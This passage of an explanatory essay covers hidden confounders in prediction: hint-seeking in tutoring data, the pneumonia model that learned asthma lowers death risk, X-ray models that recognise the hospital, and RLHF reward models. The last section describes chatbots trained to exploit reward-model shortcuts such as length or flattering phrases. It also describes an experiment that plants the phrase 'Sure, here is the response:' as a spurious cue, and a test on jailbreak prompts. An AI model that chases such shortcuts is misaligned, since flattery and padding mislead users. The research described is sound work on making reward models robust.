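Goldin and colleagues therefore fitted a model with three outcomes (right, wrong or another hint), which estimated each student's proficiency and tendency to ask for hints separately. The strongly negative effect disappeared. Proficiency after hints that pointed to a feature of the problem or stated a principle was about the same as on first attempts, and it was higher after bottom-out hints. Students also differed more in their tendency to ask than in how well they did after a hint. The sample is small and the analysis is not experimental, but it shows how a habit of asking for hints can look like a lack of knowledge in the data.

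Zhang, Worden and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Short Explanation Immediately Help?*, had far more data and measured prior knowledge in much more detail. They studied 7,179 ASSISTments students who had answered the same proportional-reasoning problem incorrectly, and checked whether each student got the next problem right. The main groups were 821 students who requested a step-by-step explanation, 3,659 who requested only the answer and 1,535 who requested no help. A neural network trained on about 1.7 million past problem attempts estimated each student's mastery of 189 skills.

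The researchers used these estimates to calculate a propensity score, the probability p that a student with a given record would request an explanation. They then weighted each comparison student by p/(1 − p), so a student with a 75% chance of asking got a weight of 3 and one with a 25% chance got a weight of 1/3. Weighting reduced the largest difference between the groups on any skill from 0.97 standard deviations to 0.17.

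Even so, students who requested an explanation were 18.5 percentage points less likely to get the next problem right than comparable students who requested nothing (95% interval: 14.7 to 25.0 points). Only about 13% of the whole sample got that problem right, so the gap is very large, and reading an explanation is unlikely to have done that much harm. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some students were "gaming the system", using help to finish the assignment without learning. They found the result robust to unmeasured confounding in a sensitivity analysis, but gaming the system is itself an unmeasured confounder.

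Another possible explanation comes from the software's rules. If students had to enter the right answer before moving on, those who didn't ask the software for help had corrected their own mistake, unless a friend or teacher helped them. They had just shown that they could do this kind of problem, which no record of their earlier work could show.

The estimated difference between students who asked for explanations and those who asked only for answers was zero, with an interval from −2.1 to +2.6 points. This supports the view that the request matters more than the explanation. If explanations were harmful, bare answers would have to be equally harmful. A simpler reading is that students make both kinds of request when they are stuck or in a hurry.

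The 228 explanation users who spent somewhat longer than average on the problem after their first response appeared to do 4.8 points better than students who saw only the answer. But the researchers selected these explanation users for their effort and did not filter the answer-only group the same way, so the difference may come from the students' diligence rather than the explanations.

The 18.5-point gap is useful for a predictive model. A help request gives information about a student's present state that 189 estimates of past mastery do not. The amount of information depends on why students ask for help, and their reasons can differ at another school.

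### Moving a help-seeking model to another country

Ogan, Walker and colleagues (2014), in *Towards Understanding How to Assess Help-Seeking Behavior Across Cultures*, tested how well such a model works on students in another country. Students aged 12 to 14 at sites in Costa Rica (85 students), the Philippines (127) and the United States (139) used the same tutor, on drawing and reading scatterplots, for 80 minutes and took a test before and after. The researchers described each student's behaviour with up to 17 features, such as asking for help on poorly known skills or answering very quickly after a hint. For each site, they fitted a linear model that used these features to predict how much a student's score would improve, then applied it to the other two sites.

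The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual improvement.

| Model trained on | Tested in Costa Rica | Tested in the Philippines | Tested in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Philippines | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| United States | −0.09 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| All three | −0.07 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The American model did slightly better in the Philippines than the model built there, but it was useless in Costa Rica. Its correlation of −0.09 there is not evidence of a reversal, because with 85 students, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.11 in either direction. The predictive value of the whole models faded, in some cases to nothing.

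Ogan and colleagues report that 10 of the 12 correlations were positive, more than chance would explain, and conclude that the models generally transfer. But that count includes models tested on data that was also used to train them. Only six of the correlations come from models trained in one country and tested in another. Five of those are positive, and a split at least that uneven would happen 22% of the time by chance.

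The evidence for a reversal comes from one feature, help avoidance, which means not asking for help on a poorly known skill. It was associated with less learning in Costa Rica but more in the combined data, and the researchers infer that it was also associated with more learning in the United States and the Philippines. The reversal remained when help avoidance was the only feature in the model, so the other features did not cause it. However, a skill counted as poorly known in the Costa Rican model if the student had less than a 15% chance of knowing it, while the combined model used 5%. The paper also gives no margin of error for either slope. The example suggests that a feature can change sign, but it is weaker evidence than the loss of accuracy.

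Differences in prior knowledge don't seem to be the main reason models transferred better between some sites than others. Average pretest scores were 63% in the United States, 33% in Costa Rica and 18% in the Philippines. The American and Philippine students' scores differed most in both average and spread, yet models transferred best between those two sites. When the researchers included the pretest score as a candidate predictor of the final score, the selection procedure never chose it.

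They think classroom habits are a more likely explanation. In earlier fieldwork, Costa Rican students often left their own computers to solve a problem together, while students in American classrooms using the same system spent only 4% of their time talking to classmates or the teacher. If friends answer most questions, the software receives a different selection of requests. In the earlier worked example, this would change how strongly knowledge affects hint use but not how knowledge is distributed. This explanation remains a conjecture because each country contributed only one site and the models didn't include a measure of how much each student collaborated.

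Even when students at two sites have similar habits, a tool that works at one may not work at the other. Ogan and colleagues cite a detector of careless mistakes that worked in both the United States and the Philippines. They also cite an animated character that reduced gaming among American students but not Philippine ones.

*A Cross-Cultural Comparison of Effective Help-Seeking Behavior among Students Using an ITS* (Soriano, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2012), which first reported these transfer results, suggests either collecting data from many countries or refitting the model for each one. The first option may not be enough, because the combined model could not predict which Costa Rican students would learn, even though they made up about a quarter of its training data.

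## What have medical prediction models mistaken for signs of health or disease?

Hospital records describe patients who received treatment, so a model trained on those records predicts how patients fare with that treatment. If doctors treat one group more aggressively than the rest, the group may do well for that reason, and the model will count membership in the group as a sign of health. The best-known example is a 1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die.

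### The rule that asthma lowers the risk of death

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults who entered 78 American hospitals with pneumonia in 1987 and 1988. They wanted to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. About 11% of the patients in the records died. Each record held 46 findings, such as age, blood pressure, blood test results and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

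They judged each model by the death rate among the patients it rated safest. Among the safest 30% or so, fewer than 1.5% died, and the eight models' rates were within one percentage point of each other.

One of the eight was a rule learner, which produces readable rules such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict death". In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) tuned it by penalizing it more for rating a patient who died "low risk" than for rating a survivor "high risk". When the penalty was 30 times as large, the rules rated 1,521 test patients as low risk, and 15 of them died, which met the project doctors' target of about 1%.

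On one of the project's datasets, the program also learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose first author had worked on the original project, describes this rule, which appears in neither of those papers. The most accurate models at the time were neural networks. The team reasoned that if the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the networks had surely found it too, and nobody could read a network to see what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received extra care, a network might have rated them as safe to send home. The team decided to go forward only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a researcher could change the weight.

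Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients with a newer readable model, which adds up a separate risk curve for each feature and for a few pairs of features. Its AUROC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. The model learned the asthma pattern again, and it also predicted a lower risk of death for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect a similar explanation for these two patterns.

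### What happens when the score decides who gets care

They attribute the asthma pattern to doctors usually sending these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that patients with asthma died less often than other patients. If so, this care was a consequence of asthma, so it is an omitted mediator, not a confounder in the strict sense.

Some invented figures show how this could happen.

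| Patients | Death rate without intensive care | Death rate with it | Share who receive it | Overall death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 24% | 8% | 90% | 9.6% |
| No asthma | 15% | 5% | 20% | 13% |

Patients with asthma do worse than patients without it at each level of care, but they do better overall because most of them get intensive care. A model that is given data on asthma but not on level of care will correctly predict that patients with asthma die less often, as long as doctors keep treating them the same way.

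Suppose the hospital now uses the model's score to decide who needs intensive care. Patients with asthma look safer than average, so the hospital gives them no priority, and only 20% get an intensive-care bed. Their death rate rises from 9.6% to 20.8%. Using the model has caused a concept shift by changing how much care these patients get.

Retraining on the new records would teach the model that asthma is dangerous, but only after the extra deaths had happened. If the hospital then went back to giving these patients intensive care, the next set of records would make asthma look protective again.

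Testing on held-out patients could not have exposed the problem, because they had received the same care as the training patients. A corrected model might even score slightly worse on them, since the asthma pattern was real in those data. Cooper and colleagues knew that their data covered only people treated in hospital, and stated that they had to assume a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This assumption could fail for patients such as those with asthma. Randomly sending seriously ill people home would be unethical, so they suggested a trial that randomised doctors instead, giving only some of them access to the model.

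Whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. In slides titled *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana describes the pneumonia model as good for health insurers but says it needs repair before it guides treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, while a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without that care.

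Repairing the model is harder than finding the fault. Caruana and colleagues can delete the asthma curve or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it may leave part of the effect in related features, such as wheezing and chronic lung disease, and retraining without asthma could move more of it there. Redrawing it requires an estimate of asthma patients' risk without special care, which these records don't contain. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), Cooper, Abraham and colleagues predicted a broader outcome that included severe complications as well as death. A patient who became dangerously ill but survived because of treatment no longer counts as a good result. But if early care prevents the complications too, the patients who receive it will still look low-risk.

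### Does asthma itself protect patients?

The evidence for the intensive-care explanation is weaker than most retellings imply. The 46 findings included nothing about treatment, so the modellers could not use them to test it. The 2015 paper states the explanation as fact, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract about the same episode, reports that the project's doctors said only that these patients had "probably" gone straight to hospital. Caruana (2017) adds in a set of slides that people with asthma often seek care sooner, which would also lower their death rate.

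Admission decisions could also explain this result. If doctors admit people with asthma for milder pneumonia, the asthma patients in hospital records will be less ill on average, and asthma will look protective for the same reason that heavy hint use looked harmful in the honours course. The models adjusted for many signs of severity, which would remove some of this effect but probably not all. The database also recorded a finding as normal if the notes didn't mention it. A patient too ill to give a medical history could therefore count as not having asthma.

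Asthma might also protect people biologically. Zein, Love and Erzurum (2017) point out in *Asthma is associated with a lower risk of sepsis and sepsis-related mortality* that some of the immune activity in asthma is part of the normal defence against infection. One of them explains in Consult QD's *Asthma associated with decreased sepsis related mortality* that they expected people with asthma to clear infections faster and so develop sepsis, the body's dangerous overreaction to an infection, less often. They tested this on national samples of US hospital stays from four years between 2007 and 2012, and on admissions to the Cleveland Clinic's hospitals.

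HealthDay's *Protective association identified for asthma against sepsis* (2017) reports that in 2012, after adjustment, patients with asthma had 0.41 times the odds of dying in hospital. If 10% of comparable patients without asthma died, about 4.4% of those with asthma would die. The reduction appeared in patients with pneumonia, urinary infections and skin infections. The intensive-care explanation doesn't easily account for this range, because asthma gives doctors much less reason to send someone with a skin infection to intensive care. Patients with asthma also had lower odds of entering intensive care (0.80 times), whereas the explanation would lead us to expect higher odds.

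These results make it less likely that priority for intensive care fully explains the lower risk among people with asthma, but they don't show that asthma protects anyone. Hospitals in 2012 may have handled asthma differently from hospitals in 1988. Patients who arrive early and get prompt treatment on an ordinary ward may never need intensive care, so a lower rate of intensive care admission could reflect better care. Everyone in the study was in hospital, and doctors may admit people with asthma when they are less ill. Patients with other allergic conditions had similar reductions in risk, which could be due to a shared immune mechanism or to a tendency for people with well-documented minor conditions to see doctors sooner.

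Researchers can help separate access to intensive care from other explanations by studying only patients who are already receiving it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) did this for people with severe sepsis in *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*. According to Klarity, a health-information site, 21.6% of those with stable asthma died, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. Priority for an intensive-care bed can't directly explain that gap, since everyone had a bed. But if doctors send people with asthma to intensive care earlier, those patients will be less ill when they arrive, and the comparison has the same selection problem. Among patients whose asthma had flared up, 35.29% died. Six deaths among 17 patients would give that figure, so the group may have been very small.

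The 1990s team needed to know what happens to people with asthma and pneumonia who stay at home, but none of these studies followed such people. If asthma itself is protective, hospitals using a repaired model will admit some people unnecessarily. If the care protects them, hospitals using an unrepaired model will send home people who need it. The second mistake is much worse, so the repair is justified even though the cause is uncertain.

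### Treatment thresholds in risk curves

Spotting the problem with the asthma rule took some medical knowledge. A feature measured on a scale can show clearer signs of treatment effects, because doctors often start treatment when a measurement passes a round number. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues use interpretable models to search for these effects. They fit a separate risk curve for each measurement and look for either a sudden step at a round number, which is suspicious because the body's own risks should change gradually, or a curve that turns downwards as the measurement gets worse.

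Creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, shows the second pattern. Higher levels should mean a higher risk of death, but observed mortality falls at the higher levels. This is probably because doctors treat these patients aggressively, which lowers their risk below that of healthier, untreated patients.

Suppose that without treatment 14% of patients with a creatinine level of 3 would die, 18% of those at 4 and 22% of those at 5. If doctors treat everyone at 5 or above and treatment halves the risk of death, the records will show death rates of 14%, 18% and 11%. A model trained on these records will rate a patient at 5 as safer than one at 3. A hospital that relied on this rating to withhold treatment would double the patient's risk from 11% to 22%.

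The same step can help researchers estimate the treatment's effect. Patients just below and just above 5 have nearly the same kidney function, so if nothing else changes at 5, the drop from about 22% to 11% measures the benefit of treatment at that point. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It doesn't show how much treatment would help a patient at 3.

The type of curve a model fits can affect whether a confounder is detected. Caruana and colleagues built their curves from many small decision trees, which allow sudden jumps in value. When they instead fitted smooth curves called splines to the pneumonia data, the model was less accurate and missed some of the detail. The tree-based curve for age showed small jumps in risk at 67 and 86. They suggest that retirement and the resulting change in health insurance might explain the first jump. The second might occur because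 doctors treat patients over 85 differently, but it could also be an artefact, since the estimates are less certain at that age.

This method won't find every treatment effect. If doctors increase treatment gradually as a measurement worsens, the curve may flatten without a step or a downturn and look like ordinary biology. Someone also has to read the curves, which is manageable with 46 features. But Caruana and colleagues also built a model with 3,956 features to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and they examined the strongest influences on three patients instead of the whole model. They still found an effect of care. A few recent outpatient visits raised the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lowered it, because many of those patients were having regular dialysis.

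Even the absence of a measurement can reflect a doctor's judgement. In the pneumonia data, the model predicted a lower risk for patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, another kidney test. Caruana and colleagues infer that doctors tend not to order the test for people who look well. At a hospital that tests everyone on arrival, the model could not use missing results to identify these patients.

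### X-ray models that recognise the hospital

In chest X-rays, the hospital is a true confounder. Its scanners and image processing affect how the image looks, and it is also linked to how common pneumonia is among the patients. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept images from an Indiana hospital network for testing.

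The NIH supplied 112,120 images, of which 1.2% were labelled as pneumonia. Mount Sinai supplied 42,396, with 34.2% labelled as pneumonia, and Indiana supplied 3,807, with 1.0%. Zech and colleagues give two reasons for Mount Sinai's high rate. Most of its images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to move. The software that labelled its images also counted a case as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The hospital therefore affected both how likely a patient was to have pneumonia and how likely the image was to be labelled with it.

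The table gives the AUROC for each combination of training and test images.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on their combined test images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals' images separately. In nearly three quarters of the pairs used to calculate the combined AUROC, the image with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the image without it from the NIH, so a model could rank them correctly by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues found that ranking images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. The published figures imply that the model trained on both hospitals correctly ranked about 98% of the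 pairs from different hospitals.

A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Some of the clues were obvious, such as the metal markers technicians place beside the patient to show left and right. But the network could also identify the source of an NIH image from most of its individual regions, so cropping out the markers would not solve the problem.

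The joint model, trained on the pooled data, did better in Indiana than either single-hospital model. But a developer could expect 0.931 at a new hospital and get about 0.815. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the second figure is uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.745 to 0.885.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues drew five samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every sample, and only the split of cases between the hospitals changed.

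| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC on both hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals where it was trained. The more the rates differed, the better the models scored at those hospitals and the worse they scored in Indiana. This widening gap is strong evidence that the models used the hospital as a shortcut. The drop in the Indiana scores alone is less certain because their margins of error overlap.

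Training and using a model at a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable test images came from the wards or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8%. Zech and colleagues only later discovered that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that one type stored its images with the colours inverted.

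Treatment can be a shortcut in images too. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and many of the NIH images labelled with this condition show one. A model could learn to detect the tube and then miss the condition in a patient who has no tube yet. Zech and colleagues warn that such a model may pass tests at other hospitals, since doctors everywhere use the tubes. Testing on outside data can only reveal shortcuts that vary between hospitals.

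A model can use a confounder if it is recorded. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of body mass index, which affects both the heart's electrical signal and the risk of a thickened heart muscle. Many diagnostic models use only the signal. In one of the paper's simulations, a high signal was a sign of disease in one group of patients and of health in the other. The second group made up 40% of the training data. A model that used only the signal did worse than guessing once that group exceeded 80% of the target population, while a model that also used the patient's group was unaffected by the shift. Using the hospital's name wouldn't help in the same way at a hospital that supplied no training data.

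Models that predict a person's age from molecular data have a similar weakness. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (Paul, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models often fail on new data because of differences in race, gender or tissue type. Even a benchmark model that performs well on many outside groups can do worse on ethnic groups missing from its training data. Paul and colleagues trained a network to predict age from gene activity in mice while discarding information about attributes such as tissue type. When they applied it to a published drug study, it distinguished treated from untreated mice in every comparison, while conventional models failed in at least one. The result is encouraging, but the test was small and in mice, so it doesn't establish that the method would work on patients at a new hospital.

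## What happens when a reward model cannot see who gave the ratings?

A reward model predicts which of two texts a person will prefer. Developers train it on recorded choices and then use its scores to train a chatbot, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The records usually contain the texts and the choice, but not what the person knew or wanted. The person's knowledge and goals are then omitted variables, and either one is a hidden confounder if it also influences which texts the person sees.

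### From choices to scores

Each training example starts with a prompt, such as a question about a medicine. A language model writes two responses, and a person (the rater) picks the better one. The reward model is a neural network that reads the prompt and one response and produces a score, r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

P(rater picks response 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

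Two responses with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1.1 points raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 75%, and a lead of 3 points raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If three quarters of raters pick the first response, its lead settles near 1.1, the natural logarithm of three-to-one odds. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predictions.

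Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its responses score higher. A shortcut does more harm here than in a forecast, because the chatbot will produce more of whatever the shortcut raises the score of.

The formula gives each response one score for everybody and treats disagreement between raters as random noise, but much of that disagreement has causes that don't appear in the text. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government service where people enter prompts and compare chatbots' responses. It warns that some users may not read both responses before voting, and that faster responses may win votes regardless of their content. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that paid raters' working conditions could also distort their choices, and that developers can test for this.

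### When raters write their own prompts

These influences are most dangerous when they also affect what the rater sees. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of user expertise in a chatbot that serves both medical experts and lay people. Experts ask about niche topics, so they get complex responses full of jargon, and they also tend to prefer such responses.

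A reward model could end up giving jargon a high score for everyone. Suppose 10,000 people each write one prompt and choose between two responses. Only some pairs contrast a technical response with a plain one, and only those show what people think of jargon.

| Raters | All comparisons | Technical against plain | Picked the technical response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2,000 | 1,000 | 800 (80%) |
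| Lay users | 8,000 | 250 | 50 (20%) |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 1,250 | 850 (68%) |

Lay users make up four fifths of the raters, but their everyday questions rarely produce a technical response. Experts therefore supply four fifths of the comparisons in which one response is technical, and a reward model that scores jargon the same way on every prompt adds 0.75 points for it. If the developer had assigned prompts to raters at random, only 32% of raters would have picked the technical response, and the model would have subtracted 0.75 points for jargon.

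A reward model also takes the prompt as input, so it can learn to score jargon higher only on specialist questions. This limits the damage, but the model is then using the prompt as a proxy for the rater's expertise. A patient just diagnosed with a rare disease may ask a specialist question too. Nearly everyone who asked such questions in the training data was an expert, so the model will score a response the patient can't follow above one they can.

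Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out three conditions under which recorded choices show how people would judge text they never saw. The recorded choice must be the one the person would make about that pair, nothing unrecorded may influence both the text shown and the preference, and every possible pair must have some chance of appearing. If the data record expertise, the last two conditions need to hold only within each group of raters with the same expertise. Even then, the third condition cannot be met literally, because there are endless possible texts. The paper therefore assumes that only a limited set of a text's features, such as topic, length and accuracy, affects preferences, and requires every combination of those features to have some chance of appearing.

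Reward models can be less accurate on rare combinations of qualities even without a confounder. In a test on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of scored responses, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar defined the better response by a formula that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. They varied the correlation between the two qualities in the training pairs, then tested the reward models on pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Accuracy on these pairs was 64.5% when the training correlation was zero and 57.8% when it was 0.9. On new pairs like the training ones, accuracy was 69.3% and 67.6%, respectively. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so this is a realistic problem.

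### Testing goals and prompts in unusual combinations

The main experiment used a dataset from Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. In one part of the dataset, raters picked the more helpful response, mostly to ordinary requests. In the other, they picked the less harmful response, mostly to prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. The rater's goal was therefore correlated with the type of prompt.

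Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied other combinations, such as judgements of helpfulness on provocative prompts, using extra labels that Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) had created for *Distributional Preference Learning*. These labels came from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, which judged the responses by the opposite goal.

The setting ρ is the share of training comparisons in which the goal matches the prompt type. At ρ = 1 they always match, as in the original data, and at ρ = 0.5 they are unrelated. Each of six training sets had 30,000 comparisons, split equally between the two goals. The researchers gave every model the rater's goal but not the prompt type, and compared three designs:

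- The **base** model takes the goal as one more input and computes a single score.
- The **multihead** model condenses the text into a shared summary of 512 numbers, then passes it to one of two scoring networks, one for each goal.
- The **adversarial** model adds a network that tries to guess the goal from the summary. Training adjusts the summary so that this guess fails while the scores stay accurate. This should strip out the prompt type, which is what gives the goal away.

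The table shows the percentage of unseen pairs that each model ranked correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

| ρ | Mismatched: base | Mismatched: multihead | Mismatched: adversarial | Matched: base | Matched: multihead | Matched: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 | 60.9 | 66.0 | 66.3 |
| 0.6 | 59.6 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 61.3 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| 0.7 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 67.2 | 67.6 |
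| 0.8 | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| 0.9 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 64.2 | 67.9 | 68.4 |
| 1.0 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 64.1 | 67.9 | 68.4 |

As ρ rises, every model gets better at the matched combinations and worse at the mismatched ones. A developer who tested only on data like the training data would see only improvement. At ρ = 1, the training data contain no mismatched examples, and all three models do little better than guessing on such examples.

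Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that separate scoring networks (the multihead model) and an adversarial network each make a model more robust to confounding. Their figures support this only for the adversarial network, whose advantage over the multihead model on mismatched pairs grows from 0.8 points at ρ = 0.5 to 2.6 at ρ = 0.9. The multihead model's advantage over the base model shrinks from 2.9 points to 0.4 over the same range, so it performs better overall but worsens more as confounding increases.

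The experiment itself also has a hidden variable, because people labelled the matched pairs and GPT-3.5 labelled the mismatched ones. When Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge by the same goal as the original raters, it agreed with them only 63% of the time. Suppose a model agrees with people on 64% of pairs, whatever the goal, and its disagreements with them are unrelated to GPT-3.5's. It would then agree with GPT-3.5 on about 54% of pairs (0.64 × 0.63 + 0.36 × 0.37), which is roughly what the models scored at ρ = 1. The disagreements are probably not entirely unrelated, but some of the drop may come from the change of labeller instead of the change of goal.

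In one respect the test was easier than real life, because the models were given the confounder, each rater's goal. Even then, they did poorly on combinations that were rare in their training data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that developers usually don't know users' goals. They suggest asking users to explain their choices, or inferring their goals from their past behaviour.

### When raters differ but the prompts are random

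If a developer assigns prompts to raters at random, expertise no longer affects what a rater sees, so it is no longer a confounder, but it still affects which response the rater prefers. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences the ratings but is missing from the reward model's inputs, including the rater's identity or goal, or even the day of the week. Their theory assumes that the response pairs are drawn at random, so it leaves out the link between rater and text that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar study.

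Hidden context can make a reward model fail on a new population even without a confounder. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose raters mostly come from high-income families. These raters would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If they make up 80% of raters and everyone follows their own interest, responses that leave out the grant win 80% of the time. At a school where 80% of students have low incomes, the same responses would win only 20% of the time, which is a concept shift.

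Random prompts also leave the question of what the single score means when raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks responses by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the other responses. Here is an example with numbers from their proof, recast as ten raters who always pick the response they value more:

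| Response | Value to six raters | Value to three raters | Value to one rater | Average value | Average share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 25% |

Six of the ten raters prefer A to B, and A has by far the highest average value. But nine raters prefer B to C, while only six prefer A to C, so B has the highest Borda count and the reward model ranks it first.

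This happens because the fit is best when each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins. If the formula predicts too few wins for a response, raising its score improves the fit, and if it predicts too many, lowering the score does. Predicted wins rise with the score, so the response with the most wins must have the highest score. In this example, the scores are about 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C, so the model predicts that 46% of raters will pick A over B, when 60% actually do.

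The ranking also depends on how often each response appears. If A and B are equally common and C makes up less than a quarter of the responses, A comes first instead. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which raising a third response's share from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. Two developers with the same raters and prompts could therefore train chatbots towards different answers if their language models wrote different alternatives, and collecting more data of the same kind would not resolve this.

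A developer also cannot recover the average value from anonymous choices. Suppose half the raters value B three points above A and the other half value it one point below, so B is better on average. If the first half instead value B one point above A and the other half value it three points below, A is better on average. The votes split evenly in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that the problem remains when raters choose with some randomness, as in the Bradley-Terry formula.

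This doesn't matter if raters' disagreements follow the same random pattern for every response, because the Borda ranking then matches the ranking by average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the average isn't always the better target, since it could let a few people with extreme preferences decide the outcome. But a Borda ranking of A and B can depend on how often C appears, which is hard to defend.

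Their own remedy is a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each response, with a wider range where raters seem to disagree. They tested it on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on a mixture of the two goals ranked the harmful response higher in 25% of pairs. One version of the new model did so in 32% of pairs when the researchers ranked responses by their average estimated score, but in only 13% when they used the bottom of the range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was two points below the ordinary model's. The method helps when the raters are unseen, because it can detect disagreement without data on who they are. But it makes the chatbot cautious where people disagree, and doesn't identify which answer a particular user wants.

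### Separating causes from unwanted features

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, that of features such as length or a flattering phrase that raise a response's score without making it better. Its method, CausalRM, splits the language model's internal representation of a response into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and computes the score only from the causal part. A second network is trained to predict the rater's choice from the non-causal part, and training alters that part until the prediction fails. A third network must rebuild the original representation from both parts, which keeps the method from discarding information.

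Yang and colleagues tested it on mathematics problems and on the Anthropic dialogue data. They compared it with a standard reward model, with GoalRM, which learns to separate good responses from bad ones by the goal they lead to, and with InfoRM, which compresses the representation to remove irrelevant detail. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. "Familiar" tests resemble the training data and "new" tests come from other datasets.

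| Test | Standard | GoalRM | InfoRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking maths solutions, familiar | 67.9 | 68.3 | 66.1 | 70.1 |
| Ranking maths solutions, new | 83.0 | 82.2 | 82.5 | 85.6 |
| Ranking dialogue, familiar | 70.6 | 71.1 | 70.8 | 72.3 |
| Ranking dialogue, new | 59.7 | 60.7 | 59.8 | 62.3 |
| Maths answers after training, familiar | 67.8 | 72.5 | 48.0 | 74.0 |
| Maths answers after training, new | 83.1 | 88.5 | 49.9 | 89.6 |

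The last two rows show how often a language model reached the right answer after training on each reward model's scores. CausalRM consistently beats the best alternative, but only by 1.1 to 2.6 points.

CausalRM's advantage was larger in a test with a planted shortcut. The researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, they added it to 30% of both. On familiar dialogue, the standard model scored 11.4 points lower than when trained on clean data, while CausalRM scored 1.7 points lower.

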